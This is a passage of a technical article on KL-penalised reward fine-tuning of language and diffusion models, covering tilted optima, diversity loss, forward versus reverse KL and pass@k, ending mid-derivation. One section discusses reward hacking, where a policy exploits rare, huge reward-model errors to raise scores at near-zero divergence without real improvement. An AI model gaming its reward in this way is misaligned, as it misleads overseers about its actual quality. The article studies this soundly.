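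For example, suppose the reference is a standard normal, N(0, 1), and the policy samples evenly from a narrow interval of width w around zero. The divergence is then about ln(1/w) + 0.92 nats. That is 3.2 nats for a width of 0.1 and 7.8 nats for a width of 0.001, and every further tenfold narrowing adds 2.3 nats, so no finite limit on the divergence allows the interval to shrink to a point. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the divergence for a policy that always produces the same stored image is finite, but it would usually be enormous.

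A policy can still become very narrow, and how much it narrows depends on the shape of the reward. Suppose the reference is N(0, 1) and the reward equals the output, a. The tilted density is proportional to exp(−a²/2 + a/β), and completing the square gives N(1/β, 1). The distribution shifts without narrowing, as in the earlier example of clusters on a plane. At β = 0.1, the outputs are as spread out as before, but the divergence from the reference is 50 nats and they look nothing like the original data.

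Now suppose the reward is −(a − m)²/2, which is highest at a target value m. The exponent becomes −a²/2 − (a − m)²/(2β), and the optimum is a normal distribution with

mean m/(1 + β) and variance β/(1 + β).

With m = 3 and β = 1, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. At β = 0.1, they are 2.73 and 0.091. As β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at the target, but its variance remains positive for every positive β.

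The penalised optimum can also be wider than the reference. If the reward is a²/2, the variance is β/(β − 1) for β above 1, which is 2 at β = 2. For β of 1 or less, the reward grows at least as fast as the penalty, so the tilted density has an infinite integral and no optimum exists.

In the illustration by Xiong and colleagues, the data form Gaussian clusters and the reward is the horizontal coordinate. This linear reward does not narrow any cluster, but the model can still lose variety because tilting changes how much weight each cluster gets. If all the clusters have the same shape, tilting multiplies the weight of a cluster centred at horizontal position u by exp(u/β), up to a common factor. For two equally common clusters whose centres are two units apart horizontally, the odds in favour of the right-hand one become 1.2 to 1 at β = 10, 7.4 to 1 at β = 1, and about 485 million to 1 at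 β = 0.1. Clusters directly above one another keep their original proportions. A weak penalty can therefore almost eliminate some clusters while leaving plenty of variety within the rest.

### Diffusion models and the starting noise

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. A flow-matching model is similar, but learns a velocity that carries the starting noise to an image, often without adding more randomness.

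The tilted distribution over final images has the same formula as for text. However, the KL divergence between two models' distributions of final images is hard to compute, so developers often penalise the divergence over the whole denoising path instead. If both models add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at a step, and fine-tuning moves the mean by d, the step contributes d²/(2σ²) to the divergence. We can add up these contributions as the model generates an image.

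The difficulty is that the starting noise is part of the path, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves its distribution alone. Given a starting noise x₀, the optimum for the path penalty is

p*(image|x₀) = p0(image|x₀)·exp((r(image) − V(x₀))/β).

This is the same rule as for tokens, but the sampler applies it only after choosing x₀. Suppose X and Y in the tree are two starting noises, and the sampler always picks each with probability 0.5. At β = 0.1, fine-tuning can make the good ending after X nearly certain, but it cannot make the sampler pick X more often. Under the tilted distribution, the odds of X over Y would be 27 to 1 and the expected reward 0.986, but the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the expected reward is 0.80. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias.

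A Gaussian example shows how the size of the bias depends on the sampler. Let the starting noise and the final output each be standard normal under the reference model, with correlation ρ, and let the reward be the output. The tilted distribution has a mean of 1/β, but fine-tuning with a fixed starting noise distribution gives a mean of (1 − ρ²)/β. With a correlation of 0.8, the mean moves only 36% as far as it should. If the sampler adds no noise after the start, ρ is 1 and fine-tuning in this way has no effect because, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note, the starting noise completely determines the image.

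### Two ways to remove the bias

In *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also train the model to sample its starting noise. The correct starting distribution is the original one multiplied by exp(V(x₀)/β) and rescaled. In the Gaussian example, this moves the mean of the starting noise to ρ/β, which raises the output mean by ρ²/β to exactly 1/β.

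The method first generates images with the pretrained model and trains a network to predict the reward from the starting noise, to approximate V(x₀). It then trains a second random process to produce the new starting noise, and finally fine-tunes the denoising steps. Any error in the estimated soft values carries over into the starting distribution. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) develops the theory more rigorously and extends it to other divergences.

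Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the original starting distribution and change the noise in the later steps. Their "memoryless" schedule adds a huge amount of noise near the start and almost none near the end, so the final image is independent of the starting noise. In the Gaussian example, this makes ρ zero, so V(x₀) is the same for every x₀ and the bias disappears. For diffusion models, the schedule matches a standard sampler called DDPM. Developers need the memoryless schedule only during fine-tuning and can switch back to noiseless sampling afterwards.

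Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, for the family of samplers they study, fine-tuning must use this schedule for the model to produce the tilted distribution under any noise schedule chosen later. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes the schedule only as a sufficient condition and derives a training loss for other schedules. Even with a different loss, the exact optimum of the path penalty is biased if the image still depends on a starting noise whose distribution is fixed.

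*Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2025) avoids the KL divergence, which it describes as intractable for continuous-time flow models. It instead penalises the squared difference between the old and new velocities, which limits the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This penalty is easier to compute but gives a weaker guarantee against collapse. For example, the Wasserstein-2 distance from N(0, 1) to the single point zero is only 1, whereas the KL divergence of that point from N(0, 1) is infinite.

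### Image diversity with and without the penalty

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model to score higher on ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. They compared their penalised method with DRaFT-1, which follows the gradient of the reward alone and relies on early stopping to stay near the original model. They measured diversity as the average distance between images in DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity. They also scored the images with HPSv2, a preference model they had not used for training. The results below are for noiseless sampling, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 test prompts each. The reward multiplier λ corresponds to 1/β, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty.

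| Model | Diversity | HPSv2 preference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 56.5 | 17.9 |
| DRaFT-1, no KL penalty | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 43.1 | 23.3 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 39.9 | 24.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 37.2 | 24.5 |

With the weakest penalty, Adjoint Matching reached about the same preference score as DRaFT-1 while keeping considerably more diversity. A stronger penalty preserved more diversity but lowered the preference score, as the theory predicts. Even with the strongest penalty in the table, the fine-tuned model was about a quarter less diverse than the base model.

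The comparison with DRaFT-1 does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the two methods also compute their gradients differently. The training algorithm matters, since another method that used the same penalised objective with λ = 12,500 kept a diversity of 53.4 but reached a preference score of only 19.7. It probably stayed diverse because it had made less progress towards the optimum.

Uehara and colleagues ran a closer comparison on eight-letter DNA sequences. When they removed both the KL penalty and the learned starting distribution from their method, the fine-tuned model produced the same sequence every time, for a diversity of 0. With both in place and a penalty coefficient of 0.005, diversity was 2.5, compared with 5.3 for the pretrained model, and the average reward was 0.98 out of a maximum of about 1.

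An entropy bonus on the denoising steps may fail to prevent this kind of collapse. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that image diversity can fall during reward training even though the policy's entropy stays constant. The entropy of a Gaussian step depends only on how much noise the sampler adds, so if the schedule fixes that amount, the network can steer every path towards similar images without changing the entropy. This steering does raise the path KL, because each step contributes d²/(2σ²). *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes KL regularisation as the standard remedy for lost diversity in image models, but warns that it can also make them worse at learning new content.

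## What the KL-regularised optimum does not guarantee

Under a KL penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a probability above zero, but that probability can be far too small to matter. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out collapse onto a few responses, although Juneja and colleagues conclude that it does. In the example at β = 0.01, the optimal policy returns A with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, so at a million samples per second, A would appear about once every 4,500 years.

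GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that under common settings even a perfect optimiser would reach a concentrated distribution, so better data, more computing power or a better algorithm would not restore diversity. They count a distribution as diverse if it gives all high-reward samples a high probability.

### The odds between two responses

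To compare two responses at the optimum, we divide the tilted distribution's formula for one by its formula for the other. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( π0(y₁) / π0(y₂) ) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

At the KL-regularised optimum, the log odds between two responses equal their log odds under the reference model plus their reward gap divided by β. No other response affects these odds.

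If two responses have equal reference probabilities, only the reward gap matters, and its effect is exponential. GX-Chen and colleagues use a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The better response is then exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. In the running example at β = 0.01, B is about 44,000 times as likely as C. The reference policy contributes a factor of 2, and the reward gap of 0.1 a factor of 22,000. Few people would care about that gap, and a learned reward could easily be wrong by as much. An entropy bonus has the same problem, because its optimum depends on reward gaps in the same way.

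Raising β to 0.1 reduces the odds of B over C to 5.4 to 1, but it also restores some probability to the mediocre A. GX-Chen and colleagues found this trade-off in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. A stronger penalty spread probability more evenly over the high-reward outputs but also gave more to the low-reward ones.

Responses with equal reward keep their reference odds at every β, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by algebra 9.9% of the time and by geometry 0.1% of the time, and fails otherwise. A checker gives both solutions a reward of 1 and failures a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses algebra about 99% of the time and geometry about 1%. Lowering β further pushes the failure rate towards zero but leaves the odds of algebra to geometry at 99 to 1.

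GX-Chen and colleagues write that training of this kind never promotes a low-support answer (one with a low reference probability). That is true only relative to other correct answers. Geometry is now ten times as common as before, so the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 samples has risen from about 5% to about 40%. With equal rewards, the optimum is only as lopsided as the reference policy's mix of correct answers. If the reference policy had divided its correct answers evenly among a hundred methods, the optimum would keep that even division. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the same formula favourably, as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward.

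When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, there may be one value of β that makes two responses equally likely:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (ln π0(y₁) − ln π0(y₂)).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common output had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of −4.05, while the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of −5.95. By the formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

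In the running example, A and B become equally likely at β = 0.78, with a probability of about 0.40 each, and A and C become equally likely at β = 0.25. But no positive β makes B and C equally likely, because B has both the higher reward and the higher reference probability. B is always at least twice as likely as C, even though a diverse generator should return these two responses most. Adjusting β moves probability between common, mediocre responses and rarer, better ones, rather than spreading it over the good ones.

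With a KL penalty, a designer can still choose rewards that make a particular mixture the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this for a target with two clusters, using a reward that corrects the log-density wherever the reference gives too little or too much probability. Penalised training then has exactly that target as its optimum. In the running example, B and C would be equally likely if C's reward were higher by β·ln 2, or 0.069 at β = 0.1. This depends on the penalty, because without it no fixed reward could make an even split the only optimum. Neither human comparisons nor a checker would normally produce the reward needed.

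### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

A common explanation for lost diversity is that reverse KL "seeks" modes (peaks in a distribution) and forward KL "covers" them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, describes methods that minimise reverse KL as susceptible to collapse, and says forward KL would cover the modes if we could sample from the target.

This intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose we fit a single normal distribution to a target with two equal clusters, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Minimising KL(fit‖target) puts the fit on one cluster and leaves the other almost uncovered. Minimising KL(target‖fit) gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the fit covers both clusters but peaks between them, where the target has almost no probability.

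Both fits are poor because a single normal distribution cannot have two peaks. If the model can represent the target exactly, both divergences reach their minimum of zero at the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a separate adjustable probability for each output. This model approximates a target with several peaks well under either divergence. A language model is much closer to this case than to a single normal distribution. However, it is not perfectly flexible, and training usually stops before the optimum, so the direction of the divergence may still affect the course of training.

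*ARMOR* (2026) gives another version of the intuition, incorrectly stating that reverse KL penalises samples that are unlikely under the reference but not missing parts of its support. If a policy drops responses with a total reference probability of m, its reverse KL is at least −ln(1 − m) nats, because their probability has to go to other responses. This lower bound is 0.69 nats for dropping A and 0.05 for dropping D, whereas forward KL is infinite in both cases. The reverse penalty for a missing response is finite, and a small β gives it little weight in the objective.

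### The optimum under a forward-KL penalty

Suppose the objective subtracts β·KL(π0‖π) instead. A little more probability on response y then raises the objective at a rate of r(y) + β·π0(y)/π(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving probability would help. Calling the common rate Λ and rearranging gives

π(y) = β·π0(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optimum for this objective and describes the penalty as behavioural cloning, meaning training the policy to imitate samples from the reference. The table compares the two optima.

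| β | Penalty | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Reverse KL | 0.025 | 0.823 | 0.151 | 0.000006 |
| 0.1 | Forward KL | 0.114 | 0.773 | 0.108 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | Reverse KL | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 0.01 | Forward KL | 0.012 | 0.973 | 0.015 | 0.0005 |

With a forward-KL penalty, the probabilities of lower-reward responses shrink roughly in proportion to β as β approaches zero. With a reverse-KL penalty, they shrink exponentially in 1/β, so the forward penalty preserves far more variety at the same small β.

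Forward and reverse KL penalties with the same β can differ in strength, because β multiplies a different quantity in each, so it is fairer to compare them at the same expected reward. A forward penalty with β = 0.038 reaches the same expected reward as a reverse penalty with β = 0.1, about 0.975. The forward-KL policy then has an entropy of 0.40 nats, compared with 0.54 for the reverse-KL policy. It returns A more often, 4.6% of the time instead of 2.5%, but it returns C only 5% of the time instead of 15%. In this example, forward KL covers more of the reference policy's mediocre responses but gives a good one less probability.

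If two responses have equal rewards, their denominators are equal too, so a forward penalty also keeps them at their reference odds. As β approaches zero, Λ approaches the highest reward and the policy again approaches "always B". The ICLR 2026 version of the paper concludes that under common settings both directions tend to concentrate probability on a single high-reward region. The arithmetic supports this for weak enough penalties, although β may need to be much smaller with forward KL than with reverse KL.

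The forward penalty also protects less against responses that the reference never produces. It averages over the reference policy's samples, so it does not directly penalise such responses. With β = 0.1, a fifth response with a reference probability of zero and a reward of 1.2 would get 71% of the probability under the forward penalty and none under reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues add that maximising reward with a forward-KL penalty, unlike with a reverse-KL penalty, is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. We therefore cannot assume that a forward-KL penalty covers modes just because minimising forward KL to a fixed target does.

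Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the opposing side in *The Choice of Divergence*, arguing that choosing a different divergence is a powerful way to build more diverse reasoning models. The two positions are partly compatible, because a different divergence changes the optimum and so may well help in a particular training set-up. However, the direction of the divergence alone does not guarantee that good responses stay common.

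### A task with two correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues tested ordinary KL-penalised training on a task where diversity is easy to measure. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write the answer in a required format. Correctly formatted answers of either number received a reward of 1, and all other outputs received 0. They trained the model with a range of penalty coefficients and several random seeds, and measured diversity as the entropy of the split between valid 1s and 2s.

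Most runs reached a reward close to 1. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, in most cases 1, which the base model already considered more likely. (With the modified reward that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, many runs kept a nearly even split.)

The rule about equal rewards explains only part of this result. For instance, if the base model's valid answers were 70% 1s and 30% 2s, the optimum would have the same split at every β. A run that stops giving one of the answers is therefore more one-sided than the optimum, unless the base model was already almost that one-sided. A run that ends up giving only 2s has also made the base model's less likely answer the more likely one, which the optimum never does when rewards are equal.

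So the experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty often fails to preserve two equally rewarded answers in practice, but weaker evidence that the optimum itself caused this. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) studies the imbalance as a training problem, tracking how the probabilities of two correct kinds of reasoning change from step to step.

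### How weak is a penalty of 0.001?

β matters only relative to the scale of the reward, so it helps to convert it into log-odds. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β = 0.001 adds 1,000 nats to the log-odds in favour of the correct answer. The 200-token response in the earlier KL budget example has a log-probability of −139 nats under the reference model, and the reward difference would easily outweigh a difference of that size between two responses.

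The table shows some coefficients used in practice on this scale. GX-Chen and colleagues used REINVENT, a program for designing drug molecules, as a baseline. It multiplies the reward by a constant, σ, which has the same role as 1/β.

| Use | Setting | Log-odds per point of reward, nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequences, Uehara and colleagues | β = 0.005 | 200 |
| Drug molecules, REINVENT | σ = 128 to 512 | 128 to 512 |
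| Value that GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used | β = 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Images, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues | λ = 1,000 to 12,500 | 1,000 to 12,500 |

These rows are only roughly comparable, because a point on an image preference score is not equivalent to a point from a checker. But every setting in the table gives at least 128 nats per point, and 100 nats per point was enough to make the policy almost deterministic in the running example.

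We can also choose β according to how much variety we want. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. To keep the odds between them no higher than 10 to 1, β must be at least 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043. That is about 43 times the value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common.

Implementation details can change the effective penalty without changing the stated β. If the program averages the KL term over 500 tokens instead of summing it, a coefficient of 0.1 acts like one of 0.0002. Many algorithms also normalise rewards, which changes the penalty's relative strength. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity* describes a method that subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the reward gap between correct and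 incorrect responses grows from 1 to 2. If only 1% are correct, the gap grows to about 10, so the same β is about five times weaker relative to the reward on the harder prompt.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. This makes the reward's scale less important, because doubling all the rewards leads to a β twice as large. But developers still have to choose the target, and a large enough target permits a policy that always returns B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that the KL term opposes the pressure towards collapse without removing it, so avoiding collapse requires careful tuning.

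### When people nearly always agree

A learned reward has no fixed scale of its own, and it can grow so large that the penalty has almost no effect. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if a proportion p of people prefer y to y′, the reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this gap into the odds formula gives

π*(y)/π*(y′) = (π0(y)/π0(y′)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability. With β = 1, if people prefer one response 90% of the time, the optimal policy favours it by odds of 9 to 1, and if they prefer it 99% of the time, by 99 to 1. With β = 0.1, those odds become about 3.5 billion to 1 and 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1.

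*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the extreme case in which everyone prefers y to y′. The Bradley–Terry rule then requires an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability whatever the KL coefficient. The policy no longer has even full support, because the earlier guarantee assumed finite rewards.

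They also point out that the logarithm gives great weight to small changes when preferences are nearly unanimous. Raising a response's chance of being preferred from 99% to 99.9% makes little difference to users, but it adds 2.3 to the response's reward, as much as raising the chance from 50% to about 91%.

Small samples often look unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of people prefer y and the dataset contains three comparisons of y with y′, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y. If they do, maximum likelihood estimates the preference as 100% and the reward gap as infinite. This is common for language models because most pairs of long responses appear in a dataset only once.

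In practice, standard RLHF has some protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise the reward model, and that it underfits unanimous data, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it is at greater risk than RLHF with a well-regularised reward model, although stopping training early can help.

One proposed solution replaces the logarithm with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that its training loss controls only the ratio between the two compared responses. Suppose the data compare only A and B, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30. A policy that gives them 0.05 and 0.03 has the same ratio as the reference, and so the same loss. It could put the remaining 0.92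 on D, which is worthless. With too few comparisons, the loss can leave the policy far from the reference even though its formula was derived from a KL-regularised objective.

### Large scores at a small divergence

The penalty is also supposed to preserve fidelity by keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail even when the divergence is close to zero. They write the measured reward as the true quality plus an error and ask how often the reference policy produces responses with a very large error.

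The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The proof constructs a policy that matches the reference except that it gives a small extra share of probability, c/t, to responses with errors above t. These responses add at least about c to the average measured reward and about (c/t)·ln((c/t)/P(t)) nats to the KL divergence, where P(t) is their probability under the reference.

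The next table shows this for c = 10, with P(t) = 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and P(t) = exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Error threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in measured reward requires less KL divergence as the errors become rarer and larger. In the last row, the policy matches the reference 99.999% of the time, so the typical response is no better than before, yet the average measured reward has risen by at least 10. The outputs are also as diverse as before. A small KL divergence and a high score therefore do not prove that training has improved anything.

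In such a case, the sum Z in the formula for the tilted distribution is infinite, and the penalised objective has no maximum for any β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tail is light, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

That independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling responses when they have large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores does not produce ever better responses. Kwa and colleagues use this example to show that the problem can occur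 even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. They suggest that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling as optimisation continued.

They also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring texts found none that would be useful for exploiting the reward errors. Using the best text 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out rare, enormous errors.

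The problem cannot take this extreme form when the reward has a limited range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as with a checker, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the expected reward by at most about 0.07. Clipping a learned reward gives the same protection, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward were clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one would receive the same reward, so training would not teach the agent to avoid the ruinous one more.

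## What training does to diversity

With perfect optimisation, training with a KL penalty would end at the tilted distribution, but real runs rely on limited samples, stop early and use the same weights for every prompt. When a trained model's outputs become less diverse, the cause could be the objective, the optimisation algorithm, or the examples and judgements that people supply as data.

### Summaries before and after RLHF

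Early reports that RLHF makes outputs less varied relied on a single measure of word overlap. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the first careful comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate summaries of Reddit posts, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and then optimised the supervised model against it using PPO with β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1 from the supervised model and 16 from the RLHF model.

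The study measured diversity in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words. The second converts the summaries into vectors and measures how much the vectors differ. The third uses a language model to check whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, and treats contradictions as a sign of diversity.

RLHF greatly reduced diversity among summaries of the same post on the first two measures, but made no meaningful difference to the third. The third result is not very surprising, because sixteen accurate summaries of one post should rarely contradict each other, however varied their wording. When Kirk and colleagues compared single summaries of different posts, the gap between the models was much smaller. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts. The clearest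 evidence therefore comes from repeated summaries of the same post.

They then raised β, which should keep the policy closer to the more varied supervised model. Performance fell, as expected, but so did the diversity of summaries of the same post. Since the optimum approaches the reference policy as β grows, its diversity must eventually return to the reference level. Either the values of β tested were too small for this to happen, or the trained policies were far from their optima.

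Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling from the supervised model, with n = 16. Across different posts, its outputs were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more so, on the first two measures. They conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the small loss of diversity across posts. But best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, so its KL divergence from the supervised model is at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats. PPO has no such limit and may have moved much further from the supervised model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of stronger optimisation.

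### Entropy during training with verifiable rewards

When models are trained with verifiable rewards, their entropy often falls very early. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gains.

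Cui and colleagues fitted a simple formula to this pattern. *No Free Lunch* (2025) restates it as R = −a·exp(H) + b, where R is performance, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are fitted constants. When H reaches zero, the formula gives a performance ceiling of b − a. It describes a correlation and does not establish that lower entropy causes better performance or that raising entropy would lift the ceiling. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting results, including work in which deliberately minimising entropy improved performance.

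A fall in total entropy doesn't have to mean less variety among correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a policy with accuracy ρ into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ·H(correct) + (1 − ρ)·H(wrong).

Here h(ρ) is the entropy of whether the answer is right, which is at most 0.693 nats, and the other two entropies measure variety within the correct and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose wrong answers have 60 nats of entropy and correct ones have 20. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers total entropy from 48.6 to 28.5 nats, even if the correct answers remain as varied as before.

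This can explain part of the link between entropy and accuracy, but not why trained models sometimes solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also found that calibration was worse when entropy collapse was more severe, as we would expect from a reward for correctness alone.

### Why updates usually lower entropy

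An update lowers entropy if it tends to favour responses that are already common. Suppose a small step changes each response's score by η times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. The change in entropy is then approximately

−η·Cov(ln π(y), advantage(y)),

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own samples. *ENVS* (2026) attributes this formula to Cui and colleagues, who found that the covariance was mostly positive during training. In the running example it is 0.014 at the reference policy. A step of η = 0.1 therefore lowers entropy by about 0.0014 nats, which matches the earlier result for β = 10.

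Entropy can also rise. *LightReasoner* (2025) notes that the covariance can be negative when unlikely actions have high advantages. For example, a model that starts to learn a rare correct answer becomes more varied before it becomes less so. *ENVS* goes too far in claiming that online policy gradients cannot raise entropy without an explicit bonus.

Entropy also depends on which responses an algorithm learns from. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) compares three kinds of algorithm. Those that learn only from successes mostly lower entropy, while those that learn only from failures mostly raise it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt, learns from both, but entropy tends to fall because models are usually more confident in their successful responses.

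Cui and colleagues developed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In *Recipe*, the documentation for the open-source training library verl, they report average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training runs, found that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not always prevent it. In runs without Clip-Cov, entropy sometimes stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, so high entropy alone did not mean useful exploration.

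### Giving the model many attempts

A more direct test of lost diversity is to give the model many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Models trained with verifiable rewards outperformed their base models when k was small, but the base models caught up or overtook them when k was large. *Does RLVR Really Teach LLMs New Reasoning Abilities?*, a summary of the work, gives the range for large k as 128 to 1,024 samples.

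Suppose the base model solves one problem 5% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time. Training could raise the first rate to 90% but lower the second to 0.01%.

| Samples per problem | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 16 | 35% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 51% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it has almost lost the ability to solve the harder problem. Yue and colleagues interpret their results to mean that training makes the model more reliably use solutions it could already find, but lose some others.

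At the optimum, training on a verifiable reward would not lower pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, on any training problem, for any k. Maximising reward alone would give probability 1 to correct answers on every problem the model can solve. With a KL penalty, the optimum also raises the total probability of correct answers above its reference value. If pass@k falls on a training problem, the optimiser has therefore failed to reach the optimum. One plausible reason is that training never samples a correct answer to a hard problem, so nothing stops updates for easier problems from lowering that answer's probability through the shared weights. The derivation gives no guarantee for new problems.

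Other fine-tuning methods do not necessarily have the same effect. According to a 2026 summary of the work by Yue and colleagues, models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning stayed well above the base model even at large k. The stronger model supplied solutions that the smaller one would rarely have sampled.

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a more favourable result for reinforcement learning. Trained versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept a clear lead over their base models as k increased, although the lead narrowed for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the experiment stopped at k = 16. The trained model in the example above is also still ahead at k = 16 and falls behind only at larger k, so this experiment doesn't contradict the results at hundreds of samples.

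Huang and colleagues trained models for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset. Models trained without a KL penalty were more accurate on similar problems than those trained with one, but their pass@k collapsed on Apex2025, a much harder set.

Results at large values of k can also overstate a model's ability, because a checker that looks only at the final answer counts lucky guesses. A guess with a 1% chance of being right will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of a base model's advantage could therefore come from varied guesses, especially when the answers are short numbers.

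### What happens when correct answers tie

If two answers earn the same reward, the objective doesn't favour either, but the training algorithm may. Suppose a and b both earn r, and J is the policy's expected reward. We have seen that the gradient changes a response's score at a rate of π(y)·(r(y) − J). Subtracting the rates for a and b gives the change in their log ratio:

d/dt ln(π(a)/π(b)) = (π(a) − π(b))·(r − J).

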